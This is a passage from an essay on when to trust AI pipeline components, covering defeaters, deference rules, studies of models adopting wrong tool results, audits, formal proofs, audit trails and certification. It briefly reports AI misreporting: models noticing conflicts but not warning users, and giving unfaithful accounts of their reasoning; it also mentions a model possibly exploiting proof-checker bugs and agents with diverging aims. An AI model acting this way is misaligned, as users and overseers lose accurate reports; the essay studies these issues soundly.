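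The chart from Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype was labelled "SAMPLE DATA". The label was an undercutting defeater, but only for readers who looked at the chart.

### Monitoring the source

Elizabeth Fricker thinks a hearer needs reasons for trusting a particular speaker and must also monitor that speaker. The hearer must be alert enough to notice any signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and must withhold belief if she does. She can do this without conscious effort and without checking the claim itself. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice that a mechanic has given two incompatible explanations.

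Components give fewer signs than people do that they may be wrong. The extracting model may return a guessed figure in the same format as one it read clearly, and the code tool can detect little beyond numbers that are missing, negative or far too large. An engineer can help by making the extracting model return the column heading with each figure. A single line of code could then catch a heading with last year's date, which would be an undercutting defeater.

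### When silence is evidence

People often reason that if something were true, they would have heard about it by now. Sanford Goldberg argues that this inference depends on coverage, meaning that somebody was likely to discover the fact and report it, and that the report was likely to have reached the hearer already. A reader of a national newspaper can infer from its silence that the prime minister has not resigned, but not that her neighbour still has his job.

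If the analyst has heard of no change to the retriever and therefore assumes that the supplier has not made one, she is relying on coverage. Suppose the chance of a change in any month is 20 per cent. If the supplier announces 90 per cent of its changes, a month without an announcement lowers the chance that a change occurred that month to 2.4 per cent. If it announces only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

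The analyst also relies on coverage if she takes the absence of a warning in the report as a sign that nothing went wrong. For a cost figure from the wrong column, this fails at the first condition, because no component after the extracting model has the accounts. Even when a component detects a problem, every later component has to pass the warning on. If the extracting model flags doubtful figures and each of the three later components passes on 80 per cent of the flags it receives, the analyst will see only about half of them.

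### Replacing one's own reasons

Even without a defeater, a receiver must decide what to do with its own reasons. One answer comes from Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority, in which two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to act on the decision instead of on their own views of the case. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) summarises her preemption thesis as the claim that a trusted authority's verdict replaces the hearer's own weighing of the evidence instead of being one more item to weigh.

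Lack and colleagues observe that people do not usually treat calculators or clocks as epistemic authorities, because they lack expertise, judgement and responsibility. But the main argument for preemption, which Lange traces to Raz and Zagzebski, requires only reliability. According to this track-record argument, someone who knows that a source outperforms her will be right most often if she adopts its verdicts. If she also weighs her own reasons, she risks replacing the source's judgement with her own less reliable one.

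### A conflict with numbers

Suppose a component has to choose between two margins, 40 and 46 per cent, and is 90 per cent confident of 40. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time reports 46. Under preemption, the component discards its own view and puts the chance that the margin is 40 at 5 per cent.

In 1,000 such cases, the correct margin is 40 in 900 and 46 in the other 100. The tool wrongly reports 46 in 45 of the 900 cases and correctly reports it in 95 of the 100. So when the tool reports 46, which it does in 140 cases, there is a 32 per cent chance that the margin is actually 40.

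Under both methods, 46 is more likely to be correct, but the probability is 95 per cent under preemption and 68 per cent under the other method. A firm that required 90 per cent confidence before a trade would therefore buy under preemption and wait under the other method. The tool's 95 per cent is an average over all its reports, and a report is more likely than usual to be wrong when a competent judge disagrees with it.

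The figure of 32 per cent depends on two assumptions. The first is that the component is calibrated, meaning that it is right 90 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent confident. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time at that confidence, the chance that the margin is 40 falls to 7 per cent. The second is that its errors are independent of the tool's, in which case both would be wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases. If both are wrong in 4 per cent of cases, only the component is right in 1 per cent and only the tool is right in 6 per cent, so the component's answer has a one in seven chance of being right when they disagree. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more accurate source in a disagreement.

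With more than two possible answers, it also matters which wrong answers the tool tends to give. Kawada and Kellis (2026) derive a formula for this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. Suppose the component gives a 90 per cent chance to a margin of 40, 1 per cent to 46 and the rest to other figures, and a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time reports 46. If the tool's errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong figures, it would rarely report 46 by mistake, so the chance that the margin is 46 rises to 95 per cent. But if half of the tool's errors come from using last year's cost, which would give 46 here, the chance is only 28 per cent, and the component should keep its own answer.

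### Which rule is right more often

The track-record argument holds if the component's confidence never varies. If its confidence rises and falls with how often it is right, weighing its own judgement against the tool's can do better than always deferring to the tool. The table gives the number of right answers in 1,000 two-option questions for a component that is right 90 per cent of the time overall and a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors.

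| The component's confidence | Own answer only | Tool's answer only | Weighing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question, and calibrated | 900 | 950 | 950 |
| 99% on half and 81% on half, and calibrated | 900 | 950 | 970 |
| 99% on half and 81% on half, but right 90% of the time on both halves | 900 | 950 | 925 |

A component that weighs both keeps its own answer only when it is more than 95 per cent confident. This gains 20 correct answers in the second row. In the last row, the component's high confidence is unfounded, and it would have done better to adopt all of the tool's verdicts.

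Lange rejects preemption for AI systems for other reasons. The user may know something that the source has not taken into account, and the source's good record makes her more likely to assume that it has. Someone who has set her own reasons aside may also be unable to notice that a source she learned to trust is a bad one. And if an opaque system gives a verdict without reasons, she has given up her own reasons and has none to replace them.

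Lange's alternative, the total evidence view, holds that the output adds to the user's reasons. The user defers to a system with proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds. The question may lie outside the area in which the system has been validated, as when the analyst asks a pipeline tested on manufacturers about a bank. There may be evidence of bias or recurring errors. A comparably reliable person or system may disagree. Or the user may have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, as when the manufacturer told the analyst by phone this morning that it had corrected its costs.

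A defender of preemption can accept the first two conditions because they are undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to stop treating the source as an authority. The disagreement is about the last condition, where the user has evidence on the question itself. Lange is right that the user should not ignore this evidence. But if the system is opaque, the user often cannot tell whether the system has already used the same evidence, and if it has, weighing that evidence again would count it twice.

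Lange's rule is also limited as an alternative. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, much as preemption requires. When one does hold, the rule does not specify how much weight she should give each side. The calculation above gives those weights, but only for a receiver that knows how often it and its source are right.

### Formal rules of deference

Philosophers have also stated deference as rules about probabilities. The simplest is to adopt the expert's credence, or degree of belief. If you learn that the expert's credence in rain is *p*, yours should become *p* too:

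P(rain | the expert's credence in rain is *p*) = *p*.

This is too strict for an expert who is informative but badly calibrated. In a case adapted from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a forecaster always puts the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. It rains every time she says 60 and never when she says 40. Anyone who knows this should be certain of rain when she says 60, rather than 60 per cent confident.

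Total trust is a weaker rule that allows this. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, if you learn that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*:

E[*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that total trust in an expert is necessary and sufficient for preferring the expert's choice to one's own in every possible decision, provided that both want the same outcomes.

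Herrmann and colleagues apply this to AI systems whose accuracy and aims are uncertain. If an agent's aims may differ from those of the person delegating, delegating every decision requires close to perfect alignment. She would have to come to share the agent's preferences among the available acts once she learned what it believes and wants. Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify, because she only has to expect the agent to get better results than she would on the decisions likely to arise. Her comparison also has to account for the better or worse opportunities that an agent with wider access may meet.

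One of their examples shows how better information can fail to make up for different aims. A box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can open it and take what is inside or leave it for nothing. She always opens it, for an average of 2. Bob can first rule out one wrong value. If he wanted only what Alice wants, letting him choose would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values each result at 4 more than Alice does or at 3 less, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens boxes she would leave and leaves boxes she would open. Her average falls to 1.92, and she should decide for herself. (The paper reports a wider gap because its total for Bob omits two of the gains that its appendix lists.)

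An extracting model can resemble Bob. If its training rewarded it for filling in every field, it will sometimes guess where the analyst would have preferred a blank. A code tool that uses whatever arrives has in effect delegated every extraction to the model. If the tool accepted figures only from tables with a standard layout, it would be delegating in the narrower way. The theory assumes that both parties maximise their expected benefit, but Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often do not.

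### How often models adopt wrong results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and altered what the tools returned. In web search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They added a false claim to document summaries written by a second model. They also changed the numbers returned by a calculation program by 1 to 100 per cent, sometimes reversing the sign as well.

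| Tool | Right without the tool | Adopted the wrong result | Adopted it on items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries from a second model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, took the search test on a subset of the questions. They adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers. On questions they had answered correctly alone, they adopted between 33 and 40 per cent.

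A high adoption rate can be rational. Many of the search questions had answers that change over time, and a model that is right about half the time from memory should usually believe a good search engine. Every altered result in the test was wrong by design, while most results in ordinary use are right. The calculations are better evidence of excessive deference. When Yang and colleagues altered the numbers by a factor of between 2 and 101, models still adopted 24.5 per cent of them, although a rough estimate would have exposed most of the errors. Models also adopted 12.6 per cent of search answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

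For calculations, six models adopted 40.2 per cent of wrong numbers when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output and 3.8 per cent when it appeared as background text. This supports Romanchuk and Bondar's suspicion that a claim can gain authority just by arriving through a tool. The comparison is imperfect because the three conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools. For search, the models showed no such preference for tool calls.

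Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight models give their own prior view. Their formula raises a receiver's prior odds to a power before combining them with the new evidence. The correct power is 1, and a power of 0 discards the prior, as preemption does. On arithmetic questions, the powers for nine models fell between 0.20 and 0.65. A model in that range that weighted the tool's report correctly would give the 40 per cent margin in the example above a chance of 8 to 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under preemption and 32 per cent under a correct calculation.

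They also found that a model is more likely to accept a wrong result if it already rated that result as likely. A second component is therefore least likely to reject the mistakes it would have made itself.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Fricker's monitoring requirement is to notice signs of trouble and withhold belief because of them. Models often notice the signs but don't withhold belief. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict while reasoning in 88 to 96 per cent of the runs in which they went on to adopt a wrong calculation. Their reasoning contained the right number in 64 to 73 per cent of those runs. Kawada and Kellis asked models in separate trials to judge a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer available. On logic problems, models used 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers that they correctly rejected in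 the judging trials.

Users seldom learn of these conflicts. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that contained a wrong result warned the user, which is very poor coverage in Goldberg's sense. If 5 per cent of an agent's answers rest on a wrong result, an answer without a warning still has a 4.8 per cent chance of resting on one.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found a similar gap in four agent systems that searched, ran code and worked through problems in several steps. Some of the more accurate systems recognised a conflict while working but mentioned no uncertainty when their final answer was wrong. The agents mentioned the conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of their work. An added instruction often made them admit uncertainty more frequently, but it also reduced their accuracy. The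 finding about recognition is less certain than the one about final answers, because human labellers agreed only 76 per cent of the time on whether a sampled step recognised a problem.

### How often models reject right results

Earlier research also found the opposite fault. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT kept a wrong answer from memory more than half the time, even when given correct evidence. It also cites ClashEval (2024), in which models accepted outside evidence more readily when their initial confidence was low.

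Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied small open models that write and run code to solve mathematics problems. In one case the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reasoned its way to 18 and gave that instead. Such cases made up at least 15 per cent of the errors for every model and set of problems tested. That figure is a share of wrong answers, not the rate at which models reject correct results. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, six models were right 99.8 per cent of the time when the calculation tool was correct and 94.2 per cent when the search results were, so they can seldom have rejected correct results on those tasks.

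One possible reason the results differ is that some models had already committed to an answer or argument. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that several models kept their first answer more often when they could see it than when the researchers hid it. Yet the same models gave opposing advice more weight than an ideal reasoner would. The mathematics models had usually written out much of an argument before the code returned its result, while a model searching for a fact may not have stated an answer yet.

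### Whether stated confidence and warnings help

Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to wrong search results and told six models to take the scores into account, but the scores had little effect. They would have had a large effect if the models had weighed evidence properly. The models adopted 73.7 per cent of the results scored 0.95 and 71.5 per cent of those scored 0.10. The gap was slightly larger when the words "High" and "Low" were used, at 74.9 and 70.3 per cent.

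Instructions have modest effects too, as *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also found. In Yang and colleagues' tests, telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered adoption of wrong results from 75.4 to 67.6 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent. If avoiding a wrong answer is worth as much as giving a right one, this instruction helps overall only when more than about 30 per cent of search results are wrong. Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of wrong results from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent for search and from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent for calculations, without lowering accuracy with correct results.

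Confidence has helped more when a separate program acts on it. Xu and colleagues calculated a model's confidence in the code it had written from the probabilities it gave to each piece of the code. Their program prompted the model to accept the result if confidence was above a set threshold, and to reconsider its reasoning and code if it was below. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Low confidence in the code is an undercutting defeater here, since it casts doubt on the calculation without favouring another answer.

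Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain why any fixed rule, including preemption, will fail in some cases. Suppose a share *f* of the documents a model receives is right. If the model always follows the document, its average score is *f* times its score on right documents plus (1 − *f*) times its score on wrong ones. A receiver that knows *f* can follow the document when *f* is high and its own memory when *f* is low, so it never does worse than a fixed rule and usually does better.

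They tested this on factual questions for which they could make the document right or wrong, scoring each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the document scored between 64 and 72 on right documents and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. The size of the disagreement between the model and the document did not show which was right. One existing method gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's answer. The weight it gave to wrong documents was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

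Their own system prompts the model several times to write down what it knows before answering, to see which statements recur. A small trained program estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The model then gives one answer from the document and another from its own knowledge. A final program uses an estimate of *f* to choose between them, or gives no answer if neither is more likely right than wrong. On questions the Qwen model could answer alone, it answered correctly only 8.2 per cent of the time when given a wrong document and an ordinary prompt, and 67.0 per cent of the time when it first wrote down what it knew. The full system scored 45.3 overall, against 29.4 for the best existing method.

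This comparison favours the new system somewhat, because the researchers set *f* to its true value, which a firm would have to estimate. The analyst's firm could estimate it by checking a sample of extracted figures against the accounts, separately for each type of document. The system also gained nothing on questions where the model lacked the knowledge, and the components that receive the cost of sales in the running example probably lack it too. A model may have learned roughly what margin a manufacturer usually reports, but its training is unlikely to have included a cost figure from accounts published later.

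## Alternatives to checking every step

Neither the analyst nor the later components in the running example will normally check the cost of sales against the accounts, so her firm needs easier ways to get evidence that the reports are right. It can audit a sample of finished reports, ask for results that come with a quick way to check them, keep a record of how each result was produced, or rely on an outside body that has tested the system.

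### Auditing finished reports

An end-to-end test runs the pipeline on questions with known answers and checks only the final output. A random audit applies the same check to a random sample of reports the pipeline has already delivered. Neither method requires knowing how many components the pipeline has or whether they tend to fail together, because any error that reaches the final report counts.

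If the firm audits 300 reports and finds no errors, that limits how high the pipeline's error rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the pipeline never makes errors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons the same warning, because some of them were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

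Let *p* be the chance that a report is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that *n* reports are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean audit rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, every value of *p* that would have made a clean audit less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that remains satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small trials of new treatments. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound simplifies to about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 reports, the rule gives 1 per cent and the exact formula gives 0.99 per cent.

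| Reports audited without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many checks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful output. If a model produces harmful output on one in every 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts will still produce none 59 per cent of the time.

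The 95 per cent describes the audit method. If a pipeline's error rate is above 1 per cent, fewer than one audit in twenty of this size will find no errors. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this pipeline's error rate is below 1 per cent, because that chance also depends on what the firm had reason to expect before the audit.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a trade gains $10,000 if the reported margin is right and loses $2 million if it is wrong. The trade is profitable on average if the report is more than 99.5 per cent likely to be right. A firm that uses the 1 per cent bound as its error rate will refuse the trade. An analyst who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would now expect one report in 302 to be wrong, and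 would accept the trade. Another standard starting assumption gives one in 602. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is known, which here would include the record of similar pipelines.

If each check takes 20 minutes, an audit of 300 reports takes 100 hours. Even a pipeline with a true error rate of only 0.5 per cent has a 78 per cent chance of showing at least one error in an audit of that size. The firm can still use such an audit, since one error in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on the error rate.

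An audit can also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a medical trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an auditor notices only half of the errors, 300 checks that find no errors limit the true error rate to about 2 per cent, not 1. If she compares each report with the document that the retriever fetched, without checking that it is the right document, the audit places no limit on how often the retriever fetches the wrong one.

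### When inputs or components change

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. The events are not independent if the 300 reports cover only 30 companies and the pipeline gets either all or none of a company's reports right. The audit then amounts to 30 independent checks, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

The probability of error stays constant only if the pipeline and the mix of questions stay the same. Suppose the audit covered only manufacturers, for which the error rate is 1 per cent. The next month, a tenth of the questions concern banks, for which the rate is 20 per cent. The overall rate rises to 2.9 per cent, although no component has changed. If the supplier replaces the retriever, the firm has a new pipeline with its own error rate, and it has not audited any of the new pipeline's reports. The old bound may still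 hold, but the firm can no longer infer that from the 300 checks.

Such changes are routine. Rabanser and colleagues note that firms migrate databases, change the formats programs use to exchange data and update agents' tools, so they recommend repeating tests over time. A program that monitors for unusual inputs can help an organisation decide when to retest. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an alarm from such a program as a reason to reassess the system, but warns that the absence of an alarm does not prove that the old guarantee still holds. After a material change, an organisation may need to suspend automatic approval and audit a new sample.

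Another option is to audit continuously. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) proposes this for electricity grids, where operators must know whether the network would survive the loss of any single part. A fast approximate model selects which cases can skip the full calculation. In each period, the operator also runs the full calculation on a random sample of that period's cases. Because the evidence comes from the same period, the resulting guarantee does not depend on how accurate the fast model is or whether conditions have changed. The method requires full checks of about 15 to 20 per cent of cases indefinitely.

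A firm that audits fewer reports detects large changes in the error rate quickly but takes longer to detect small ones. With ten random checks a week, it has an 89 per cent chance of finding an error in the first week after the error rate jumps to 20 per cent. If the rate rises only to 4 per cent, the chance is 34 per cent. If a week's checks find no errors, that week's error rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent. The firm has to combine many weeks to get a useful bound, and so has to assume again that nothing changed between them.

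### Results that carry a cheap check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. It makes no difference whether the answer came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess, because the person checking it doesn't need to trust the source or examine the steps that led to it.

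The history of the four-colour theorem shows what happens when the check itself is long. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that relied on a computer.

To prove that four colours are enough for any map, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five and considered one with the fewest regions. They drew up a list of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions and argued, largely by hand, that any such map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a map containing it could not be the smallest, because a smaller map would also need five colours. So no smallest such map exists, and therefore no map needs five colours. The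 computer took over a thousand hours, and no mathematician could repeat its work by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He argued that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof and see for herself that the conclusion follows, whereas a crucial step in this proof rests on a report that a machine ran a program and obtained a certain result. He concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, as physicists know their results, and that accepting it changed what counts as a proof.

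He was right that the grounds had changed, but they had not necessarily become worse. Mathematicians could survey Kempe's flawed proof and still believed it for eleven years. In 1981, Ulrich Schmidt examined part of Appel and Haken's argument and found a significant error in the work done by hand, which they later corrected. People who check a long proof rely on their own attention and memory, and on colleagues to read the sections they skipped.

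Georges Gonthier took a different approach, which he describes in *Formal Proof* (2008). By 2005, he had written the whole proof of the four-colour theorem, including the computer's part, in the language of a proof assistant called Coq. Coq's kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed rules of logic. The proof runs to tens of thousands of lines, but a reader doesn't have to follow them or trust the software that helped to write them, because the kernel should reject any invalid step.

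She does have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers had found about one critical bug in Coq each year. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on such a bug. The risk may be higher with a model whose training rewards any proof the kernel accepts, since it could come across a flaw that nobody knew about. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

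The reader must also check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Gonthier counts two regions as neighbours only if they touch somewhere other than a corner, a point where three or more regions meet. If he had counted corners, the theorem would be false, since five slices of a pizza all meet in the middle and would need five colours. A definition by which no two regions were ever neighbours would be more dangerous, because one colour would always be enough and the kernel would correctly accept the proof of a worthless theorem. No proof checker can detect such a mistake, because it has no access to what the mathematician meant.

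In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. For a result with a Lean proof, a mathematician can run the checker and compare the formal statement with the manuscript's claim. For the others, she has to read the argument or rely on the model's track record. Her justification depends on the model's reliability only if she relies on that record.

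Formal proof takes a lot of work because a person or model has to write out every step. It also works only for claims that people can state exactly in a formal language. The code tool's division in the running example qualifies, but "This figure is the manufacturer's cost of sales for this year" does not, because its truth depends on what the accounts contain and what their headings mean.

### Records of sources and reasons

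Although an extracted figure cannot come with a proof that it is correct, the extracting model can return the document, page, line and column with each figure, so that the analyst can look it up in a minute without searching 100 pages. Records are also useful after someone discovers an error. If the retriever confused two companies on 3 March, the firm can use a log of what each report used to find the reports it has to correct.

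Marchal and colleagues propose a fuller record, a "justificatory audit trail". On request, an AI agent should be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it chose its sources, and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also be able to say what conditions would make its conclusion no longer hold. They compare this record to the methods section of a scientific paper.

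One proposal for systems in which agents consult one another is to record every exchange in a standard format, in logs that nobody can alter afterwards. Each query would be logged with its purpose and the querying agent's credentials, such as its owner and model version. The reply would be signed and include a summary of its sources. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs, and its reasoning would be logged too.

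This could help the analyst see where two pipelines diverged. But Marchal and colleagues recognise several drawbacks. Records of who asked what could be used for surveillance, and keeping them for large numbers of agents would be difficult. Long explanations take time to read, and research suggests that some users ignore them while others trust the system more just because it gives an explanation. A more basic problem is that current models often give a plausible account of how they reached an answer when they reached it some other way. A log kept by ordinary software shows which page the extracting model received, but the model's explanation of why it chose a figure from that page is another unverified claim.

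In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes language that gets somebody to act from language that helps somebody understand, and worries about explanations that look like the second but serve only to win approval. In the research he cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. A source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

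He therefore proposes recording every consequential choice with a condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. If the record of a decision contains neither such a condition nor reasons from which a reader could work one out, the decision looks the same as a rubber stamp. He recommends recording the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, the degree of confidence and a "falsifier", the finding or change that would reverse the choice. A related convention requires every report of finished work to list what its author did not verify. In the running example, the reviewing model would then have to report that it never saw the accounts.

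Since a model can invent a falsifier, Lumbroso adds a reconstruction test. Someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts whether a given change to the task would alter the choice. The tester then runs the same version of the model on the original instructions, with and without the change, withholding the record both times. In Lumbroso's example, a model's output recommends one login method for a mobile app, but another if the app must be able to cut off a user immediately. Adding that requirement should change the choice, while changing the app's colours should not.

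| | The choice changes | The choice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader predicted a change** | The prediction is correct | The stated condition may be empty, or the model may have been right to ignore it |
| **The reader predicted no change** | The record may omit a reason, or the model may be unstable | The prediction is correct |

A correct prediction shows that the record is a good guide to the model's behaviour, but the behaviour itself may not be sensible. Suppose the extracting model always takes the first column of figures, and its record states that it would have returned a different number if the columns had been in another order. The record would pass the test, and it would still be useful, because an engineer who read it would see that the model will fail on accounts that put last year's figures first.

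Lumbroso's evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. His three main examples come from his own work with AI systems, with no comparison, and a skilled user might have done as well without the convention. He has not run the reconstruction test on any case, although he has more than a thousand records to try it on. When he audited ten falsifiers that supporters of the convention had written in ordinary use, all ten described the consequences of a wrong choice instead of what would reverse the choice, so none met the convention's central requirement.

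His best example of a record being useful is modest. While maintaining widely used software, he and an AI collaborator drafted a recommendation to change a default setting and included their reason. The collaborator then compared that reason with the code and found that the setting had been that way since 2022. They withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake on record. The stated reason made the error easy to find, but someone still had to check the code.

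### Certification by a third party

The economic argument for Schmidt and Blatt's view that most users must rely on certifiers is that certifiers can spread the work of testing across many users. One firm needs 100 hours to audit 300 reports. If 200 firms use the same pipeline, a certifier can audit 3,000 reports in 1,000 hours, or five hours per firm. If that audit found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be ten times lower than from a clean audit of 300 reports. The certifier may also have access to the supplier's tests and staff, which a single customer would not.

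A certifier can assess an agent's reliability without seeing inside the models. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) presents a method that samples an agent's answers repeatedly and compares them with known answers to calibration questions. It produces one reliability level for each combination of agent and task. Across five models and five sets of tasks, these levels ranged from 66.5 to 96.8 per cent. The analyst therefore needs a certificate for the kind of question she asks, because one for the agent in general would mean little.

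Testing alone cannot show that a system meets very strict standards. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Aviation certifiers therefore also examine the design. For example, they require critical software to behave the same way every time, and they analyse how parts can fail. Such evidence is scarce for language models, so a certifier of an AI pipeline can seldom support a claim much stronger than the test sample allows.

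A certificate is testimony from people, so the analyst can assess it in familiar ways, by asking whether the certifier is competent, who pays it, and what it would lose by being wrong. A certifier that depends on suppliers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Suppliers may also prepare for the test instead of improving the system, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that the resulting high scores could create a false sense of security. Even an honest certifier measures the average error rate only on its own sample of questions. If most of the 200 firms ask about large companies and the analyst asks about small ones, that average may be much lower than the error rate on her questions.

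### Who checks the checks

Each of these arrangements moves trust to something else that can be wrong, such as an auditor, a kernel, a log or a certifier. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming made up of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model solves a problem if its code passes automatic tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after professional developers had checked an earlier collection for unfair tests and unclear instructions.

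In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems in a 500-problem coding benchmark that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are sound. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so nobody could tell from a score how well a model programs.

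The screening was fallible, like any other check, though not careless. Rabanser and colleagues had the same problem with a test of customer-service agents, in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the 26 sound tasks, the agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results more closely. Some agents had looked overconfident because the test marked their confident, correct answers wrong.

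A sceptic can turn such cases into a general argument called Agrippa's trilemma. Anyone who gives a reason for a claim can be asked to give a reason for that reason. They can keep giving reasons forever, return to a reason they have already used, or stop at a claim for which they give no reason. None of these seems to justify anything. In a pipeline, the firm could add a reviewer for every reviewer, have two models check each other, or declare that the last check is good enough.

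Morandín-Ahuerma (2026), in *Agrippa's Trilemma Revisited*, argues that machine learning systems show all three patterns. Developers validate results with data that need validating in turn. A recommendation system influences what people watch, then treats what they watched as evidence that its recommendations were good. And users accept the output of a successful model without any access to how it works. Morandín-Ahuerma rejects both the demand for full transparency and the attitude that a system is valid if it works. He proposes three minimal conditions for an opaque system's output to be justified:

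- *Coherence.* The output fits the regularities the model has learned and stays stable when the input changes slightly.
- *External validation.* People supervise tests of the system's performance, including tests under altered conditions, by criteria they can trace.
- *Sensitivity to intervention.* People can evaluate, change or suspend the system's conclusions.

He anticipates the objection that this replaces truth with usefulness. He answers that truth remains the aim, but that in these systems we can understand it only as the stabilising of reliable connections, and that justification is a continuing practice of making correctable judgements. This concedes too much. Whether the manufacturer's margin is 40 per cent doesn't depend on how stable the pipeline's connections are, and a pipeline can be very stable while always reading last year's column. He also considers the complaint that his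 conditions are too abstract to guide engineers, and replies that he is offering a philosophical framework, which others should translate into requirements such as traceable decisions and robustness tests.

The conditions also do not defeat the sceptic, who can ask what validates the external validation. But they suggest a sensible way to accept the third option. People have to stop checking somewhere, and it is less arbitrary to stop where others can inspect the work and resume checking. SWE-bench Verified's problems and tests were public, so researchers could eventually find the faults and stop relying on the scores. A supplier's private test would have been harder to correct.

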